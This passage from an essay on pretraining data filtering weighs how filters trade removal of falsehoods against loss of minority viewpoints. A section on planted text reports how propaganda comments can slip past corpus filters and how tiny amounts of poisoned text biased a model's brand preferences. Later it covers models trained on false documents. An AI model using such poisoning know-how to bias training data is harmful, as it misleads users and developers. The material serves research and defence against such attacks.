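For web pages, a second outlet would have to be another developer's training data. Suppose ten developers each keep 10% of pages. If their filters were unrelated, a page would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one corpus, but if all ten developers used the same filter, the chance would be 10%. Real filters fall between these extremes. Some favour forum posts and others don't, but some developers reuse other teams' classifiers. The political stances in different corpora are also very similar, although this could come from the web itself rather than from a shared standard.

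A scientist can read a paper in whichever journal published it, but a model trains only on the pages its own developer selects. If that developer filters out a page, it doesn't help the model that another developer kept it, though the model might still pick up the argument from other pages or a web search.

A filter is also more consistent than a group of referees, since the same classifier gives the same page the same score every time. A hard cut-off removes every page that scores below it, whereas a paper that most referees would reject may still reach a lenient one. An author whose paper is rejected can answer the criticism, revise the paper or send it to another journal, but the café owner will never know that a filter discarded her post.

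## Can a developer keep out falsehoods without losing views?

A developer can choose a different filter. Ideally, it would keep pages with false claims much less often than pages with true ones, and keep pages with minority views about as often as pages with majority views. Nobody seems to have tested any method on both counts. Most alternatives to strict filtering are meant to raise models' test scores, so we have to infer their effect on views from how they work.

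### Filtering less

The simplest option is to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. An English-language filter kept 28% of the tokens, a rule against repetition kept 45%, and a rule requiring common words such as "the" kept 50%. The other two versions used whole pipelines. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13%, and the DataComp-LM pipeline, which ends with a quality classifier, kept 2%. The team then trained models of several sizes on each version, often going over the same text many times.

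Models were scored on how well they predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written documents. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. Training on unfiltered text therefore made these larger models better even at predicting the kind of page that an educational classifier keeps.

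However, unfiltered text needs far more computing power to outperform filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, it overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to a whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text could outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, and their samples were at least 24,000 times smaller than the crawl. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited.

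A model can also get better at predicting text without giving truer answers or a fairer balance of views. Unfiltered text would include the café owner's post, but also all thousand copies of a press release. A small random sample contains few duplicates, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect.

Mohri and colleagues also worked out when a filter helps on a question with one right answer. If p is the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, and the model answers in proportion to that text, the gain from filtering is

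gain = −ln[p + (1 − p) × r_false / r_true]

where r_false and r_true are the retention rates of pages with wrong and right answers. Suppose a filter keeps wrong pages at half the rate of right ones. If 90% of the text was right to begin with, the model's probability of answering correctly rises to about 95%, a gain of 0.05 nats. If only half was right, it rises to 67%, a gain of 0.29 nats. A filter that keeps both at the same rate gains nothing, however strict it is, and one that removes most of the correct pages on a subject can do harm.

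Filtering less should therefore reduce accuracy only a little on textbook facts, which are mostly correct on the web. It could reduce accuracy much more where a false claim is common and well written. Krestnikov points out that deliberate campaigns produce consistent falsehoods, the kind that small models mostly failed to resist.

### Planted text

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text could enter training data through public comment sections. They planted comments in copies of crawled pages to avoid affecting real websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that planted text could enter the training data through 0.13% of all crawled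 pages.

The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from real ones. They passed 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, and the team found that replacing those comments with planted text did not significantly change that rate. If a developer dropped only the quality classifier, which passed 47% of the pages that reached it, roughly twice as many comments of both kinds would get in, so the planted share would stay about the same.

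Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When such text made up 0.001% of the tokens, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 64% of test pairs, compared with 52% for a clean model. Further training on ordinary example answers removed most of this effect, at least for a simple preference between brands, bringing the figures to 54% and 51%.

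One suggested defence is to strip comments from pages before training. This would remove campaigners' comments, but also those of the dozen people who replied to the café owner's post. Filtering comments separately from the main text would preserve more of those replies, though a classifier that can't recognise propaganda on a whole page may not recognise it in a comment either.

### Removing only the worst text

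A developer could also filter mildly, since classifiers seem to help mainly by removing bad text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on filtered web pages sometimes did better on tests than models trained on the reference corpus itself. They also divided one reference corpus into ten bands by the filter's scores. As the filter became stricter, models got better at predicting text in the top band and much worse at predicting text in the bottom band, even though the developers had chosen the whole corpus as an example of good text.

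A mild filter limits how much of a view can disappear. If a view has a share m of the pages on a question, and a filter removes a fraction d of those pages, the worst case is that every removed page expresses that view:

smallest possible share = (m − d) / (1 − d)

If 20% of the pages on a question express a view, that share can't fall below 15.8% when a filter removes 5% of the pages, or below 11.1% when it removes 10%. A filter that removes 90% of the pages could eliminate the view.

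Looser filtering usually lowers test scores, as the DataComp-LM comparison showed, but filtering too strictly can lower them too. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens each from a web dataset that its makers had already cleaned. Training on the tokens with the highest quality scores gave the worst results, and training on the same amount from a wider range of scores worked better. The researchers think this happened because the top-scoring pages were so similar.

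Loosening one filter can also lead developers to rely more on another. Li and colleagues relied on CuraWeb's four thresholds to catch the low-quality pages that their relaxed rules let through. Each extra threshold can compound small differences in how often pages expressing different views pass the filters.

### Selecting for variety

Some methods choose varied text on purpose. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent documents, with similar documents getting similar lists. The method scores each new document by how much it adds to the documents already chosen:

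score = Σ zᵢ² / (fᵢ + λ)

zᵢ is how far the document points in direction i, fᵢ is how much of the chosen text already lies in that direction, and λ is a small constant. A document that lies entirely in a direction with 20% of the chosen text scores about 5, while one in a direction with 1% scores about 100. Choosing half of a web crawl this way increased a standard measure of variety by 21% over random selection and raised the average score on seven tests from 47.7 to 48.2.

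In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare documents by their gradients, meaning the changes that training on each document would make to a small model. They look for documents that would change the model in different ways, and can also balance this variety against FineWeb-Edu's quality score. Selecting for variety alone raised average test scores by 0.4 and 0.5 points over random selection on two datasets, while selecting for both variety and quality raised them by 1.5 and 1.4. The optimisation took about 8 hours of processor time, compared with 576 for each training run. On FineWeb, the pages chosen by the combined method had an 87% overlap with those chosen for quality alone.

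Neither method necessarily preserves viewpoints, and neither team measured them. Two newspaper articles on opposite sides of the minimum wage share a subject, a style and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be almost identical. A method that spreads out embeddings could treat the second article as a near-copy of the first and choose a page about beekeeping instead. Gradients might separate the articles better, because a model has to learn different words where they disagree, but those may be only a few words among hundreds. Balancing the mix of topics doesn't necessarily preserve viewpoints either, because both articles are on the same topic.

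Selecting for variety can also favour falsehoods. An unusual conspiracy theory adds more variety than another accurate page about vaccines, so a developer would still need to check accuracy. He and colleagues include such a check in their method. A language model rates sample pages on 11 qualities, including factual accuracy. The team combines these ratings into a few independent scores and selects the best pages on each. Training on these pages instead of randomly selected ones raised average accuracy on five tests from 63% to 66%. But a page needs to do well on only one of the combined scores, so an inaccurate page could still be selected.

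### Labelling pages instead of deleting them

A developer could keep a doubtful page and tell the model where it came from. During training, each document would begin with a label, such as its web address, and the model would learn how often each kind of source makes a claim. Without a label, its probability of making the claim is an average over sources:

P(claim) = Σ P(claim | source) × P(source)

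Suppose that 100 pages discuss whether a vaccine causes an illness. Ninety are on medical sites, where 1% say it does, and ten are on campaign sites, where 90% do. A model that followed these frequencies would make the claim 9.9% of the time without a label, 1% with a medical site's label, and 90% with a campaign site's. It could still describe the claim and who makes it, but would rarely assert it if the developer had it answer as a medical site would. Deleting the campaign pages would also bring the rate down to 1%, but the model would then learn the campaigners' arguments only from medical sites.

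Mohri and colleagues found a case where the lack of a label matters. When they added documents with shuffled words to the training text, large models eventually got better at predicting ordinary text overall. But the advantage disappeared on the first word of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the words are in order. A user's plain question may also give a model little sign of which kind of source to draw on.

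In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary training on average while using a third less data. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5, compared with 37.8 for a stricter quality filter. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

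The label also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed 4chan's. Training with scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the main benefit comes from marking which pages share a source.

Quality labels have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but educational quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model rate documents on five qualities, including factual accuracy, and put an overall label from "low" to "high" before each document. This raised a model's average test score from 43.1 to 48.7. But they labelled only the mathematics and code in that experiment, and most of the gain was on those subjects.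 They found the ratings noisier on ordinary web text, where most disputed claims appear.

Unlike adding web addresses, rating pages takes extra compute. By the formula Cui and colleagues use, reading a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. Having a rating model with 3 billion active parameters read every page would therefore add about 13% to the compute needed to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters on the same text.

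A model might also learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on statements matching the names to the people. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Accompanying questions and answers showed that statements with one string were always true and those with the other always false. The team then trained the model on new statements, some beginning with one string and some with the other, but all true and without any questions. When tested, the model made more use of the new statements that began with the string that had marked true statements.

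The effect was small and the data were artificial. In one variation, the strings were right only 95% of the time, and the model relied more on the string than on whether a statement fitted the other evidence. A model that learned to trust a good newspaper might therefore believe the newspaper's occasional mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories could gain trust in the same way if enough pages seem to support one another.

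Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from different sources. The models' answers favored claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this. The sources appeared in the prompt, not in training data, so source labels in pretraining may work differently.

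A developer who labels sources must still choose which one the model should follow by default. If the model always answers as a newspaper would, the café owner's argument may become as rare in its answers as if a filter had deleted her post. But a user could still ask for the argument and get a version learned from people who believe it. A neutral label such as "small-business blog" would help with that, whereas the model might learn from the label "low quality" to associate her view with bad writing.

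Someone also has to write the labels. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models can reproduce human ratings of a source's reliability moderately well. That may be good enough to mark sites that invent stories, but the human ratings may themselves favour one side of a contested question.

### Several models trained on different text

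A view that one model loses could survive in another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. They repeated this ten times and measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

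A single model did best at first because it had all the data. But it deteriorated quickly, and the group of four models did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved over time. The advantage of using several models was greater when the models were larger.

This evidence comes from models that learn from each other's output, not from models trained with different quality filters. Hodel and West divided the text at random, so no group of models had a particular viewpoint, and better prediction of Wikipedia doesn't show that the models retained more opinions. The idea would help preserve dissenting views only if developers used filters that excluded different views and people consulted more than one model. A single developer could train several models and combine their answers, but would have to do a separate training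 run for each or give each a smaller share of the data.

### An audit of retention rates

Whichever option developers choose, they could check how it affects the range of views before training a large model. An audit would start with a list of questions, some settled and some contested, and a sample of unfiltered pages about each. Auditors would label every page twice, once for the position it takes and once for the accuracy of its checkable claims. On a contested question, they wouldn't count the disputed conclusion as an error. Different people should assign the two labels, without seeing the name of the site, so that their opinion of a position doesn't affect their judgment of its accuracy.

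The auditors would then run the pages through each filtering step and record how many remain after it, much as Graf and colleagues did for planted comments. This would show which step causes a loss. The table gives an invented result for 10,000 pages on one contested question.

| Pages | Before filtering | After filtering | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority view, accurate | 7,200 | 864 | 12% |
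| Majority view, inaccurate | 800 | 72 | 9% |
| Minority view, accurate | 1,600 | 128 | 8% |
| Minority view, inaccurate | 400 | 24 | 6% |

This filter reduces falsehood, because it keeps inaccurate pages at 0.75 times the rate of accurate ones, among both majority and minority pages. But it also keeps minority pages at 0.67 times the rate of equally accurate majority pages, so inaccuracy can't explain most of the loss of minority pages.

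The same counts give figures for three of the four outcomes, if pages are counted in place of claims. The share of inaccurate pages falls from 12% to 8.8%. The minority view's share falls from 20% to 14%. This reduces viewpoint diversity from the equivalent of 1.65 equally common positions to 1.50, by the formula used earlier for models' claims. If a survey found that 25% of experts hold the minority view, the calibration error in the text would grow from 5 percentage points to 11.

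Checking whether dissent is still represented requires a closer reading of the pages, because the 152 surviving minority pages might contain every main argument for the minority view or all repeat the same one. People who hold that view could list its main arguments before seeing the results, then check how many still appear in pages written by supporters.

The labelling would be a large job, but language models could do much of it. Detecting the difference between retention rates of 10% and 6% takes about 720 pages on each side. If a fifth of the pages that take a position support the minority view, auditors need about 3,600 pages that take a position. When Mohri and colleagues searched for pages by keyword, only 7 to 22% of the results supported or refuted the answer to a question. If that share were 10%, the auditors would have to sort through about 36,000 pages for each question.

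Labelling mistakes would hide some of the bias. Suppose the majority view starts with 80% of the pages, and a classifier assigns a fifth of the pages on each side to the wrong view. Half of the pages labelled as minority would then express the majority view. If the minority view's true retention rate were 0.6 times the majority's, it would look like 0.82 times. People would need to check a sample of the labels, particularly those for the less common view.

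After training, the developer should also check the model's answers, using more than direct questions about facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. Where the effects on direct questions were largest, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time, but false choices in a decision game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Models also sometimes answered a factual question correctly but still made decisions that leaned towards the false answer. Models trained on false posts about a bushfire kept saying that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer repeated the inflated number of arrests.

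A developer could use the audit's results to compare filters that do about as well on tests and choose the one that treats equally accurate pages on both sides most equally. The developer could also repeat the surviving minority pages in the training data. In the example, using each of them 1.5 times would cancel the filter's bias, although it wouldn't restore arguments the filter had removed entirely. There would be no reason to do this on a settled question, so the developer should publish the list of questions the auditors treated as settled and let outsiders challenge it.
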